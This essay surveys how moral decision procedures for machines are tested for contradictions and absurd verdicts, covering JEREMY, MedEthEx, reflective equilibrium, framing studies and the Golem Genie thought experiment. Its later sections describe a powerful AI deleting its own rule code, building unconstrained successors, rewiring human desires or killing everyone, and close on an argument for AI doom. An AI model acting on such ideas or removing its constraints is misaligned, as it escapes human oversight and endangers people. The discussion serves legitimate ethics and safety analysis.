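# Self-consistency tests for machine ethics: checking a moral decision procedure for absurd verdicts across many cases

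## What is being tested, and what counts as failing?

A moral decision procedure takes a description of a situation and returns a verdict on what may, must or must not be done. People use such procedures informally ("keep your promise unless somebody will get hurt"). Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to make machines themselves behave in ethically acceptable ways, have been writing them into software since the 1990s. A self-consistency test runs a procedure over many cases, real and imagined, and looks for verdicts that contradict one another or that nobody could accept. The procedure may be a formula, a list of written rules or a language model trained on human text. Philosophers have long tested moral theories this way, usually one counterexample at a time, but a computer can work through thousands of cases.

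Testing a moral procedure is harder than testing most software, because nobody has a full list of right answers. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) pointed out in *Why Machine Ethics?* that a good chess program wins games and a good robotic vacuum cleaner cleans floors, but engineers have no comparable task specification for moral behaviour. Software testers call a source of correct outputs a test oracle. For moral verdicts this oracle is incomplete, because people agree firmly about some cases, disagree about others and have never considered most. Much of the work is therefore to find failures without knowing the right answer in advance.

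### Procedures and criteria of rightness

A criterion of rightness states what makes an act right, while a decision procedure is the method an agent uses to work out what to do. The standard example of how the two can differ is utilitarianism, the family of theories on which agents should promote overall well-being. According to *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, utilitarians almost universally advise against using their theory as an everyday decision procedure. For example, people shouldn't choose a breakfast cereal by estimating how each brand would affect the world's total well-being. Under multi-level utilitarianism, well-being remains the criterion, but people should follow tried rules of thumb, such as not lying, stealing or killing, which are expected to lead to better results than constant calculation.

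Some critics rejected act-utilitarianism on the grounds that applying it to concrete situations is impractical or leads to paradox. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that these objections confuse an account of what makes acts right with a method for making decisions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's investing analogy, total return is what makes a stock investment good, but the best way to choose may be to buy an index fund.

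Self-consistency tests check decision procedures. If a program adds up pleasures and returns a monstrous verdict, a utilitarian can reply that utilitarianism does not imply that anyone should run that program. That may be right, but the designer still has to install some procedure, and the utilitarian criterion can help in choosing one. It is less clear how far utilitarian advice against calculating applies to machines, because much of it is based on how often people miscalculate.

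### Four qualities of a theory that a machine could follow

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) lists four properties an ethical theory should have before it is given to a machine. It should be consistent, never making the same action in the same circumstances both right and wrong. It should be complete, with an answer for any dilemma the agent might meet. It should be practical, so that an agent can follow it. And the actions it requires and forbids should agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists.

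Anderson and colleagues began with hedonistic act utilitarianism, on which the right action is the one likely to yield the greatest net pleasure, and wrote a program for it called JEREMY, after Jeremy Bentham. For each action and each person affected, the user enters a rough estimate of pleasure and a likelihood. The program scores pleasure from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable) and likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds the results. An action very likely to delight one person and somewhat likely to annoy another scores 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.1. JEREMY selects the action with the highest total and treats tied actions as equally correct. Anderson and colleagues judged that the theory was consistent and complete and could be made practical. It fails to match intuition, because one can construct a case in which it permits killing one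 person to save five.

W. D. Ross's theory does worse on these four criteria, although nearly everyone finds its components plausible. Ross listed seven *prima facie* duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, each of which a stronger duty can override. He left it to intuition to settle conflicts between them. Anderson and colleagues argued that such a theory, without a decision procedure, can fail on all four criteria. When one duty makes an action right and another makes it wrong, the agent has no single answer to follow and can rationalise doing whatever he or she wanted by declaring the convenient duty stronger.

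The Andersons also hold that machines are well suited to showing the consequences of following a theory consistently. A program makes only the exceptions its programmers wrote into it, whereas a person can quietly make one when the result looks bad. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009), Anderson and Anderson add that programming a theory requires settling details that philosophers can leave vague.

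Those details can cause problems of their own, however. JEREMY's scale stops at −2, so an agonising injury and a bad afternoon can receive the same score. Near-certain agony for one person then counts as −1.6, and near-certain mild enjoyment for three people counts as +2.4, so the program would recommend an act that causes both. Bentham's theory need not recommend it, because it counts the intensity of each pleasure and pain. A tester who finds an absurd verdict therefore has to ask whether it comes from the theory or from the coding.

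### Three kinds of test

Many builders of ethical machines have done little testing. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 49 papers describing 48 systems and found that over half offered either no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. The rest used either tests against some standard or formal proofs, in about equal numbers.

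An internal consistency test checks for contradictions among a procedure's own principles and verdicts. It requires only the procedure and some cases, or a statement of the principles precise enough to reason about. Because it requires no moral judgements, it is easy to run and hard to dispute, but it can also miss almost any seriously immoral verdict. For example, the paperclip maximiser, an imagined and very capable AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, need never contradict itself. A procedure that returns no verdicts never contradicts itself either, so testers have to check completeness separately.

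An invariance test changes a case only in ways that should not matter morally and checks that the verdict stays the same. It extends the Andersons' consistency requirement from circumstances to descriptions of circumstances. If two wordings describe the same dilemma, a procedure that answers them differently has called one action both right and wrong. The tester needs pairs of cases and a judgement that the difference between them is irrelevant, but does not need to know the correct verdict. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), the instructions for rewriting a dilemma are to change exactly one morally irrelevant detail, such as the weather or the time of day, or to remove one non-essential sentence, and to alter no more than about a tenth of the text.

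Calling a detail morally irrelevant is itself a moral judgement, and people can get it wrong. For *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), the researchers manually reviewed the material they added but still would not guarantee that it was irrelevant for all purposes, because they consider irrelevance "highly subjective and contextual". Some changes are easier to defend as irrelevant. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) examines whether three models rate the same act differently depending on who the user claims to be, and it is hard to see why the wrongness of an act should depend on who asks about it.

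Invariance tests also miss sensitivity to factors they do not vary. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a language model trained to argue decisively about moral conflicts. The model kept its verdicts when the researchers reordered the options, so it would have passed a test that varied only their order. But on a benchmark that presents a conflict from both parties' perspectives, it still sided with the narrator 44.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% before the training.

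An acceptability test compares verdicts with firm moral judgements that people hold independently of the procedure. Here, a verdict is absurd when nearly everyone judges it unacceptable on reflection. This is the only one of the tests that can catch a procedure that is coherent and stable but morally terrible, but its input is also the most open to dispute. Tolmeijer and colleagues reviewed the available standards and found problems with each. Popular opinion varies between cultures and has been badly wrong, as when people across much of the world accepted slavery. Experts in ethics disagree on fundamental questions, and the law doesn't cover most everyday matters, including most lies. They also thought the practical difficulty was easy to exaggerate, since laypeople and experts largely agree about what decent behaviour is in many domains. An acceptability test is most reliable in those domains,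 though even there it can miss absurd verdicts in cases nobody thought to include.

### One procedure, tested by hand

One procedure that could be tested is "choose the option that saves the most lives". In one test case, a river has flooded, and a rescuer with one boat has time for one trip. Five people are on a roof to the east and one is on a roof to the west. The procedure returns "go east".

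It is easy to show that the procedure is internally consistent for any case with a clear headcount. Each option gets a single number, so no option can be both better and worse than another, and there can be no circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This argument covers infinitely many cases, which no sample could. The procedure does have a gap when options tie, as when there are two people on each roof. If it requires every top-scoring option, it requires two trips when there is time for only one, and if it requires neither, it is incomplete. A rule that the rescuer may take either tied option closes the gap, and JEREMY handles ties in much the same way.

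The same case can be reworded as "If the boat goes east, one person will drown. If it goes west, five will drown." The facts are the same, and a person applying the procedure converts the deaths into rescues without noticing. A crude program that searches the text for the number of people "saved" finds none in either option and rates the options as equal. The program fails an invariance test even though nothing is wrong with the principle. For a machine, reading the case is part of the procedure, so the test checks the reading as well as the principle.

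Painting the boat a different colour doesn't change the verdict, nor should it. If the person on the western roof is instead the rescuer's daughter, the procedure still returns "go east". That counts as a failure if one thinks family ties matter in such a choice, and as a pass otherwise. The rewriting instructions in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* avoid this problem by forbidding changes to relationships, intentions and outcomes.

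The Transplant case, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the acceptability test. Five hospital patients each need a different organ to survive. A sixth person, in for routine tests, is a match for all of them. A surgeon could secretly kill the sixth to save the five, and nothing else will save any of them. Because five lives outnumber one, the procedure returns "operate", a verdict most people find abominable.

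An obvious repair is to choose the option with the fewest killings and, among those, the one that saves the most people. The repaired procedure spares the sixth person, since the five would die of natural causes. But suppose the five need organs because somebody tried to murder each of them. Doing nothing would then result in five killings and operating in one, so the repaired procedure again returns "operate", which most people still think is wrong. Both versions rank options by fixed numerical rules, so the same proof of consistency applies to both, but it doesn't reveal either verdict.

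### Written and learned procedures

How to test a procedure depends on how it was made. Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005), in *Artificial Morality*, divided the field into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches and noted that different strategies call for different criteria of success. A top-down designer turns a theory or a set of rules into software, while a bottom-up designer lets the machine learn from human judgements. Delphi, a language model for everyday morality, learned from 1.7 million human annotations, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026).

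A tester can read a written procedure and look for problems before running it. Allen, Wallach and Smit thought that the principles philosophers propose would often recommend incompatible actions, recommend none, or require tracing consequences without end. A learned procedure usually has no such text, so the tester has to run it on cases and infer what it does. The cases must also be new to it. If the judgements used for the acceptability test were among the training examples, a high score may show only that the machine is reproducing them.

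MedEthEx, a medical advice program by Anderson and colleagues, combines the two approaches and is small enough to check by hand. When a competent patient refuses a recommended treatment, the program advises whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Its designers supplied three duties in advance: avoid harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy. Each action gets a score on each duty, which yields 18 possible cases. The program learned a principle from ethicists' answers to four of these cases, and the principle gave the right answer in the other 14. The program advises trying again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to any preventable harm or to a severe loss of benefit. The method follows the idea of reflective equilibrium, the state people reach by revising principles and case judgements against each other until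 they fit.

In software the principle consists of four clauses, each setting minimum differences between the scores of two actions. The clauses give consistent rankings in all 18 cases, placing accepting the refusal first in 11 and trying again first in 7. In other cases they can produce contradictory rankings. One clause ranks an action above its rival if it is at most one point worse on harm, three on benefit and one on autonomy. If action A beats action B by one point on every duty, the clause correctly ranks A above B, but it also ranks B above A, because B is within the limits. This cannot happen when a patient refuses treatment, because the two actions then always differ by at least two points on autonomy. Anderson and colleagues hoped to try the principle on other dilemmas involving the same duties, where the contradiction could arise.

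With learned procedures, a contradiction can also indicate a fault in how the designers describe cases. Anderson and Anderson consider two dilemmas that have identical scores, though ethicists give a different answer to each. No procedure that works from the scores alone can agree with the ethicists on both. They conclude that either the cases differ in some morally relevant feature that nobody has recorded, or the scale is too coarse to show the difference.

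## When does an absurd verdict refute the procedure that gave it?

Philosophers call an argument a reductio when it refutes a principle by deriving an unacceptable conclusion from it. The procedure implies verdict V in case C, V is unacceptable, and so the procedure is wrong. For the Transplant case and the procedure "choose the option that saves the most lives", the argument runs:

1. When a surgeon can save five patients only by secretly killing a sixth, the procedure returns "operate".
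2. Operating would be wrong.
3. A correct procedure never returns a wrong verdict.
4. Therefore the procedure is not correct.

The third line, which people usually leave unstated, holds for criteria of rightness, because a criterion that gives the wrong verdict in even one case is a false account of what makes acts right. It is too strict for decision procedures. A dosing rule that goes wrong for one patient in a million may still be the best rule a doctor could follow, and an absurd verdict from such a rule shows only that it has a fault. The designer then has to ask how often the machine would meet a case like this one, how much harm the verdict would do and whether any available procedure does better. "Save the most lives" does badly even by this standard. Hospitals always have patients waiting for organs and healthy people coming in for tests, so a surgeon who followed the procedure would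 regularly have reason to consider killing a healthy person for their organs.

### Four replies and what they cost

A defender can reject the first premise by disputing the description of the case. In a real hospital, nobody can guarantee secrecy. Transplants sometimes fail, and if the killing were discovered, frightened people would avoid hospitals and some of them would die. Once the procedure counts those deaths, it may return "do not operate". But this makes the sixth patient's life depend on the odds of getting caught. Suppose the operation would save a net four lives, and exposure would lead to 100 deaths. The procedure then forbids operating if the chance of exposure is above 4% and requires it if the chance is below 4%. Most people who object to the killing would still object if the surgeon were more discreet. A bolder defender says that the case is impossible, so the procedure needs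 no verdict on it, but then the designer has to know in advance which situations the machine will never face.

Another reply is that somebody misapplied the procedure, perhaps by leaving future patients out of the count. Sometimes this is true, and the test has found a bug. But the defender has to say what counts as correct application before seeing the verdict. Otherwise he or she can blame every bad verdict on misapplication, and no test could count against the procedure. A utilitarian might instead keep utilitarianism only as a criterion of rightness and tell surgeons to follow a firm rule against killing patients. This replaces the calculating procedure that was under test with a new one, which needs its own tests.

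The defender can also accept the verdict, as some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion (that a vast population of lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, very happy one). The argument's second premise is that the verdict is wrong, but the verdict is absurd because nearly everyone rejects it, and they could be mistaken. Defenders often try to explain the mistake. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgments and intuitions*, one might argue that people produce the standard counterexamples to consequentialism in response to morally irrelevant factors such as disgust, though such conclusions are controversial. Doubting one intuition also raises doubts about others. Most people rely on intuition when they agree that the rescuer with one boat should go to the roof with five people on it, and anyone who trusts that judgement but dismisses the one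 about the surgeon needs a reason for treating them differently.

Finally, the defender can amend the procedure. Putting "fewest killings" first did not work, because it returned "operate" again when the five patients were victims of attempted murder. A flat ban on killing handles both versions, but it also forbids diverting a runaway trolley from five people to a side track where it will kill one, which many people think is permissible. The doctrine of double effect separates the surgeon's case from the trolley case by treating harm used as a means as worse than harm that is a side effect. The surgeon uses the sixth patient as a means, while the death on the side track is a side effect. A machine that followed the doctrine would need a reliable way to tell means from side effects, which adds a new source of error. Designers can also add an exception so narrow ("never take organs from patients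 who came in for tests") that the procedure passes this test but fails on the next similar case.

### Rawls and reflective equilibrium

Any of these replies can be right on some occasion, so a tester needs a way to choose among them. The political philosopher John Rawls worked one out in his first published article, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), which begins with whose judgements should count. Competent judges have at least normal intelligence, know the relevant facts, weigh reasons with an open mind, try to allow for their own biases and can imagine other people's interests as their own. Rawls defined competent judges by these traits rather than by the principles they accept. If accepting certain principles made somebody competent, the agreement of competent people could not support those principles.

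Rawls then narrowed competent judges' judgements down to those he called "considered". To make one, a judge must have looked carefully into the facts, have nothing to gain or fear from the decision and feel certain of it. Competent judges at other times and places must have decided similar cases in the same way. The judge must also not have reached the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle, because verdicts that a principle produced are not a fair test of it.

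The next step is to look for principles that would give the same verdicts if a competent person applied them deliberately. Rawls thought the only way to show that a set of principles fails at this is to find considered judgements on specifiable cases where the principles give a conflicting verdict or none at all. This is the reductio with its second premise restricted to considered judgements, so not every feeling of outrage counts.

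Even then, the verdict does not always refute the principle. Rawls asked that a reasonable principle fit considered judgements, win acceptance in open discussion and settle hard cases in ways that nearly all competent judges find acceptable. He also asked that, when the principle conflicts with some of their judgements, people decide on reflection that the judgement was mistaken. For example, people often blame others for traits that those others could not have changed by choosing to, but frequently withdraw the blame when confronted with a rule against it. Rawls thought it desirable, though not essential, to be able to explain the original mistake, for instance by a false factual belief or a narrow bias. Somebody who accepts "operate" would therefore have to show that people give up their objection once they see that it conflicts with saving the most lives. So far most people have kept the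 objection and rejected the procedure.

Transplant would not count as evidence under Rawls's 1951 rules. He excluded hypothetical cases and preferred conflicts likely to arise in ordinary life, because people have had a chance to reflect on those. Reflective equilibrium, the method that grew out of his work, is more permissive in practice. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) quotes a standard description in which people can revise their case judgements, their principles and the theoretical considerations behind both.

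In reflective equilibrium, people compare the replies by how much each would make them revise their views. To accept "operate", they would also have to change what they think about consent, what doctors owe their patients and who may decide what happens to a person's body. Giving up one procedure would require much less revision. The comparison would instead favour accepting the verdict if the procedure explained nearly all of their other firm judgements and conflicted only with one they were unsure of.

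A common objection, pressed by Richard Brandt in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), is that this method may only make people's prejudices consistent. If they start with bigoted judgements and make them fit together, they end up with coherent bigotry. Rawls's filters remove some of the danger. They exclude a slave owner's verdict in favour of slavery because he stands to gain from it, and they exclude judges who cannot imagine the slaves' interests as their own. But somebody has to decide who meets that last condition, and a society that underrates the slaves' interests will probably think that its respectable citizens meet it. The method cannot detect an error that all the judges share. Designers who collect judgements from a single profession or culture face the same problem, however carefully they reconcile them.

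### How much one intuition should count

Unlike reflective equilibrium, probability theory gives a rule for how far a single conflict between a verdict and an intuition should lower confidence in a procedure, provided that one can put numbers on one's trust in the intuition. Suppose a designer is 60% confident that a procedure is correct, meaning that all its verdicts are right. The procedure then returns a verdict that seems wrong to the designer. The designer estimates that a verdict seems wrong 20% of the time when it is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong, and that an incorrect procedure would have an 80% chance of erring in this case.

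If the procedure is correct, the chance of a hostile intuition is 0.2. If the procedure is false, the intuition can arise because the verdict is wrong or in spite of its being right, so the chance is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

By Bayes' rule, confidence in the procedure after the intuition is

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.76) = 0.12 / 0.424 ≈ 28%.

If the intuition is instead weak, appearing 50% of the time when the verdict is right and 60% when it is wrong, the chance of a hostile intuition from a false procedure is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58. Confidence in the procedure then falls only from 60% to 0.30 / 0.532, or about 56%, because people would have the intuition almost as often if the verdict were right.

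Someone who was 95% confident in the procedure at the outset would still be about 83% confident after taking the stronger intuition into account, so two people can agree on how reliable the intuition is and still disagree about whether it refutes the procedure. The effect also depends on how often a false procedure would err in the case being tested. If it would err only 20% of the time, the stronger intuition lowers confidence from 60% to about 47% instead of 28%. Testers therefore learn most from cases that a false procedure would probably get wrong.

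If the designer had a second, equally strong intuition against the procedure's verdict in a different case, their confidence in the procedure would fall from 28% to about 9%, assuming the two intuitions are independent. If one bias produces both, the second adds little evidence, and running the procedure on a thousand similar cases does not help much either.

### How reliable are intuitions about cases?

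Nobody can measure those error rates directly, because nobody has the answer key. Researchers can, however, run invariance tests on people.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether the order of paired trolley cases affected professional philosophers' judgments. In Switch, somebody diverts a runaway boxcar from five people to a side track where it kills one. In Push, somebody stops it by pushing a person in front of it. Of the philosophers who saw a Push-type case first, 73% rated the two cases as morally equivalent, compared with 54% of those who saw Switch first. The order also seemed to influence their principles. Later in the questionnaire, 62% of the Switch-first group endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% of the others. The order affected philosophers at least as much as non-philosophers.

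Critics offered more charitable explanations. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood pointed out that the participants might have learned something from the first case that rationally changed their view of the second. Regina Rini found it strange that experts would react afresh to famous cases instead of remembering their usual answers, and suggested that those who shifted might have had no settled opinion.

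In a larger study designed partly to answer such doubts, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), questioned 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to think about arguments on both sides and about other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. Across both groups, 24% rated Push and Switch as equivalent when Switch came first and 45% when it came second. Neither the forced reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Philosophers who said that they had held stable opinions beforehand were just as susceptible as the rest. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated their pair of cases as equivalent went from 26% to 56%. (Some of them saw a version of Push with a trapdoor.)

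Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster. When the options described how many people would "die", 79% of the philosophers chose the risky one, compared with 32% when equivalent options described how many would "be saved". But the order of the trolley cases no longer affected philosophers' endorsement of the doctrine of double effect (59% and 62%), so the most worrying result of the first study did not replicate.

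Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five kinds of bias on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one case, participants judged whether a man should divert a shark, which would save five swimmers and kill a fisherman. Half read that this would result in the swimmers being saved, and half that it would result in the fisherman being killed. The wording significantly influenced laypeople but not philosophers. Over all five cases, however, framing influenced both groups, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Horvath and Wiegmann concluded that nobody can predict without empirical evidence where philosophers will do better.

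These effects show that intuitions can fail, but not how often. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, argued that a framing effect undermines a judgement only if it is likely to have determined it. In one experiment she discussed, participants judged a man who lies to sell a defective car. When they were asked about a stranger first and a friend last, 88% judged the lie worse when the buyer was a friend. When the order was reversed, 66% did. She inferred only a 22% chance that the order had determined any given participant's judgement.

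McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, rejected this kind of inference because a difference between two groups gives only the net change. If reversing the order would move 30% of people one way and 8% the other, the totals would differ by 22 points even though 38% of people had changed their answers. To avoid this problem, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested the same people under different framings. McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, all comparing positive wordings such as "lives saved" with negative ones such as "lives lost". In studies that gave each wording to a different group, the average answers differed by 0.50 standard deviations. Correcting for journals' preference for striking results reduced this to a small difference of 0.22.

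For a reductio, the stability of the particular judgement it uses matters more than averages over many dilemmas. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's larger study, changing the order of the cases moved the average rating of Switch by a full point on a seven-point scale, but the rating of Push by only 0.3. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had 288 people judge six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, with only the characters' names changed. On average, 14% of the answers crossed from one side of the scale to the other, but for Transplant only 8% did, the lowest rate of the six. People who had changed an answer once were more likely to change again in a third round, so the changes did not seem to come from reconsidering the dilemmas.

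The objection to the surgeon is therefore more stable than most judgements in this literature, and a tester has better reason to rely on it than on a fine comparison between two trolley cases. It could still be wrong, because a bias that everyone has all the time would also pass every one of these tests.

### Outlandish cases

Intuitions may be less reliable when the case is bizarre. Jakob Elster's *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?* (2011) considers two objections to using such cases. One is that moral principles exist to guide action in this world and need not give good answers in others. The other is that people's intuitions about strange worlds are untrustworthy.

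R. M. Hare used something like the second objection to defend utilitarianism in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He held that upbringing gives people intuitions suited to the situations they are likely to meet. A deep aversion to killing patients serves surgeons well in real hospitals, and they would feel it in the Transplant case whether or not killing was right there. If Hare is correct, the intuition against the verdict is almost as likely when the verdict is right as when it is wrong, and the calculation for the weak intuition applies. But if the aversion is so useful in real hospitals, a designer has a reason to build it into the machine, and a machine that has it will not return "operate".

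*Experiment THIS!*, an essay on libertarianism.org, quotes Derek Parfit's distinction between "deeply impossible" cases, which break the laws of nature, and cases that are merely technically impossible. Transplant is neither, since surgeons transplant organs every day. Its unrealistic features are the certainties that all five patients will recover and that nobody will find out. A tester can replace these with high probabilities and see whether the objection weakens. If it doesn't, the objection did not depend on those unrealistic features.

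Jonathan Dancy raised a different problem in *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics*. Even if people judge an imaginary case correctly, a real case that shares all the features they relied on may differ in some other way that changes the answer. He concluded that extracting principles from imaginary cases and applying them to real ones is "hopeless". This problem matters more for repairing a procedure than for refuting it. "Save the most lives" is supposed to cover every case, so one wrong verdict shows that it does not. But a rule that a designer writes in response to Transplant may not suit the next hospital case.

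*How to use imaginary cases in normative theory* (2022) uses a distinction from social science to sort criticisms of imaginary cases. An experiment has internal validity if it measures what it claims to measure, and external validity if its result carries over to other settings. Imaginary cases can fail in both ways, but the paper argues that this is not a decisive objection to using them, any more than it is to using experiments. Designers also have a practical reason to include some strange cases. A machine acts on the description it receives, and a faulty sensor or a dishonest user can give it a description of a situation that would never occur.

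### Can machine ethics do without intuition?

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, argue that designers should not rely on moral intuition at all. They criticize the Andersons' method, in which a program learns principles from ethicists' answers to cases. They point out that an intuition is not an argument, that irrelevant cues can sway it and that it gives no guidance when ethicists disagree. The Andersons would not let machines choose in disputed cases, but Hooker and Kim reply that not choosing is also a choice. They add that a major reason for building autonomous vehicles is that human error causes accidents, so it makes little sense to build human moral intuitions into the machine if those intuitions are unreliable too.

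The paper's evidence that ethicists are unreliable is indirect. It cites a review of whether ethicists' behaviour matches their beliefs, not whether their intuitions are sound, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments are better evidence, but they found large shifts in some judgements and small ones in others, which is a reason to select intuitions carefully, not to discard them all.

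Hooker and Kim derive rules from formal requirements on an agent's reasons, rather than from intuition. One such requirement is that the agent could still act on those reasons if everybody with the same reasons did the same. They say that this leaves only matters of fact to human judgement. Yet they criticise the Andersons with a counterexample, in which a company could satisfy the media and raise its share price by giving false testimony that sends a manager to prison for a fraud she did not commit. To avoid recommending this, the Andersons' system has to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 if 10,000 people would each gain one point of benefit, but only at −2 if there is a single shareholder. Hooker and Kim object that the value of the manager's autonomy should not depend on how many people stand to profit.

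That complaint relies on a moral intuition, though it looks like one about consistency alone. The inconsistency arises only because the system has to keep the manager out of prison in both cases. A designer who saw nothing wrong with imprisoning her could score the violation at −2 every time and be consistent.

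## What would a powerful machine do if it followed a moral theory exactly?

People who accept a moral theory seldom do everything it implies. A utilitarian surgeon who works out that killing one patient would save five will almost certainly not do it, because of the law, colleagues and ordinary revulsion. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagined an agent without these restraints, an unstoppably powerful genie who announces that it will return in fifty years to collect a set of consistent moral principles and enforce them throughout the universe. If nobody has a set ready, the genie will adopt the first logically coherent theory that anyone states to it. After that, neither people nor the genie can change the principles.

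Muehlhauser and Helm called such a machine the Golem Genie, after the golem of Jewish folklore, which in some stories does exactly as it is told, with results nobody intended. The thought experiment is an acceptability test in which the tester imagines a universe shaped entirely by one decision procedure and asks whether anyone could accept it. Checking the procedure for contradictions doesn't help, because the genie accepts only consistent principles.

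### Power and literalness

Muehlhauser and Helm expected every existing moral theory to fail this test because of two of the genie's properties. Its "superpower" lets it reach its goals by methods no human would think of. Its "literalness" means it acts only on precise specifications of rules and values.

A machine following the same moral theory can act very differently when it has more options. Suppose it maximises total pleasure, and that an ordinary person uses 1,000 units of resources and enjoys 100 units of pleasure, while a tiny digital mind replaying one blissful moment uses 1 unit and enjoys 1. If the machine can only choose the music in a care home, it plays songs the residents like. If it can turn any material into minds, it replaces each resident with 1,000 tiny minds, which together enjoy ten times as much pleasure.

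This makes ordinary testing less informative. According to *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009), researchers in machine ethics tend to assume that people will be more powerful than the machine, will supervise it as they improve it step by step, and can test it in surroundings much like those in which it will work. Any of these assumptions could fail for a machine far more capable than people. As its knowledge, abilities and incentives change, motives that once produced harmless behaviour can produce catastrophe. For example, even if the pleasure maximiser chose music sensibly in a thousand tests, the results would not show what it would do with a factory.

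The assumption that a machine would follow a moral theory literally seemed more plausible in 2012 than it does now. Muehlhauser and Helm described common sense as a set of psychological adaptations that humans have and an artificial mind may lack. But language models learn from human text and can often tell what an instruction is for. *Kantian deontology for AI* (2025) defends a related claim about Kant's ethics, arguing that transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, have a functional equivalent of practical judgement, which lets them take account of the morally important facts of a situation.

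A machine that understands what its designers meant would avoid disasters that come from a crude specification of a moral theory, but not those that the theory implies when correctly understood. It therefore matters which kind of disaster each of Muehlhauser and Helm's cases describes.

### Pleasure, suffering, desires and rules

A machine that followed hedonistic utilitarianism exactly would maximise pleasure, and it might do so by filling its part of the universe with tiny digital minds, each running a continuous loop of the most pleasurable experience possible. This conclusion rests on only three claims: nothing but pleasure counts, it counts equally wherever it occurs, and tiny minds produce more of it from the same resources. The third claim is factual and could be false, since such minds might feel nothing. If it is true, the theory itself implies this outcome, and a hedonist has to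 welcome it or amend the theory.

Other versions of the case depend on how a programmer defines pleasure. Neuroscientists have found that certain "hotspots" in the brain add a pleasure "gloss" to sensations that are not pleasurable in themselves. If the programmer based the definition on this finding, the machine could use drugs or surgery to apply as much gloss as possible to a single experience that is easy to supply, such as lying still on the ground. If the programmer counted any reward signal as pleasure, including the number that a learning program receives for doing well, the machine could build trillions of tiny minds and raise each one's number as high as possible. A hedonist can fairly object to this last version, since a large number in a computer's memory may not be a pleasure.

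Negative utilitarianism aims to minimise suffering. Dead people do not suffer, and a painless death adds no suffering, so a machine that minimised human suffering would kill everyone painlessly. A more careful definition of suffering would not change this, and if the theory also counted animal suffering, the machine would kill animals too. A different theory, which gives suffering extra weight but also counts happiness, can avoid this conclusion as long as there is enough happiness.

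The next goal is to satisfy as many human desires as possible. Muehlhauser and Helm argued that a powerful machine could probably do this better by rewiring people's brains than by building a utopia that catered to their present desires. A person's desires are often incoherent, so no world could satisfy all of them. Different people's desires also conflict, as when two people both want to win the same race. The machine could remove both problems by making everybody want only to lie quietly on the ground. Whether the theory implies this depends on whether it counts only the desires people have now or also those they would have after the rewiring. "Satisfy human desires" doesn't specify which, and what happens to humanity could depend on that omission.

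When rules conflict, the machine has to break one. Even a single rule can be impossible to follow. If a machine must never harm a human, but every available action, including doing nothing, will harm somebody, the rule forbids every option. The Golem Genie would not accept such rules, but a designer might not notice the problem until the machine faced such a case.

Muehlhauser and Helm's further objection concerns how designers build rules into a machine. If the rules are separate from its goals, the machine will treat them as obstacles. It could delete the part of its code that contains them or build another machine without them. If the designers write the rules into the goals, they have to define words such as "harm" and "human", which raises the same problems as defining pleasure. For example, a machine that equated harm with pain could injure people under anaesthetic.

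*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) nonetheless recommends keeping goals and constraints separate. A cleaning robot's goal would be to keep a house clean, and its constraints would be not to harm visitors or damage their property. Developers could test such constraints thoroughly and share them among systems with different goals. Muehlhauser and Helm's objection is strongest against a machine that finds the best way to reach its goal before it applies the constraints. If the constraints remove forbidden actions before the machine compares the rest, it has less opportunity to work around them. But deleting the constraints is also an action, so the designers would have to make sure the constraints forbid it.

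### Danaher's reconstruction

The story of the genie is vivid, but it is not yet an argument about AI. The philosopher John Danaher supplied one in an essay for IEET, a technology-ethics think tank. In slightly shortened form, it runs:

1. If an entity is vastly more powerful than humans and has goals that contradict or undermine theirs, doom for humans is likely to follow.
2. Any superintelligent AI that people create is likely to be vastly more powerful than they are.
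3. Any superintelligent AI that people create is likely to have goals that contradict or undermine theirs.
4. Therefore, if there is superintelligent AI, doom for humans is likely to follow.

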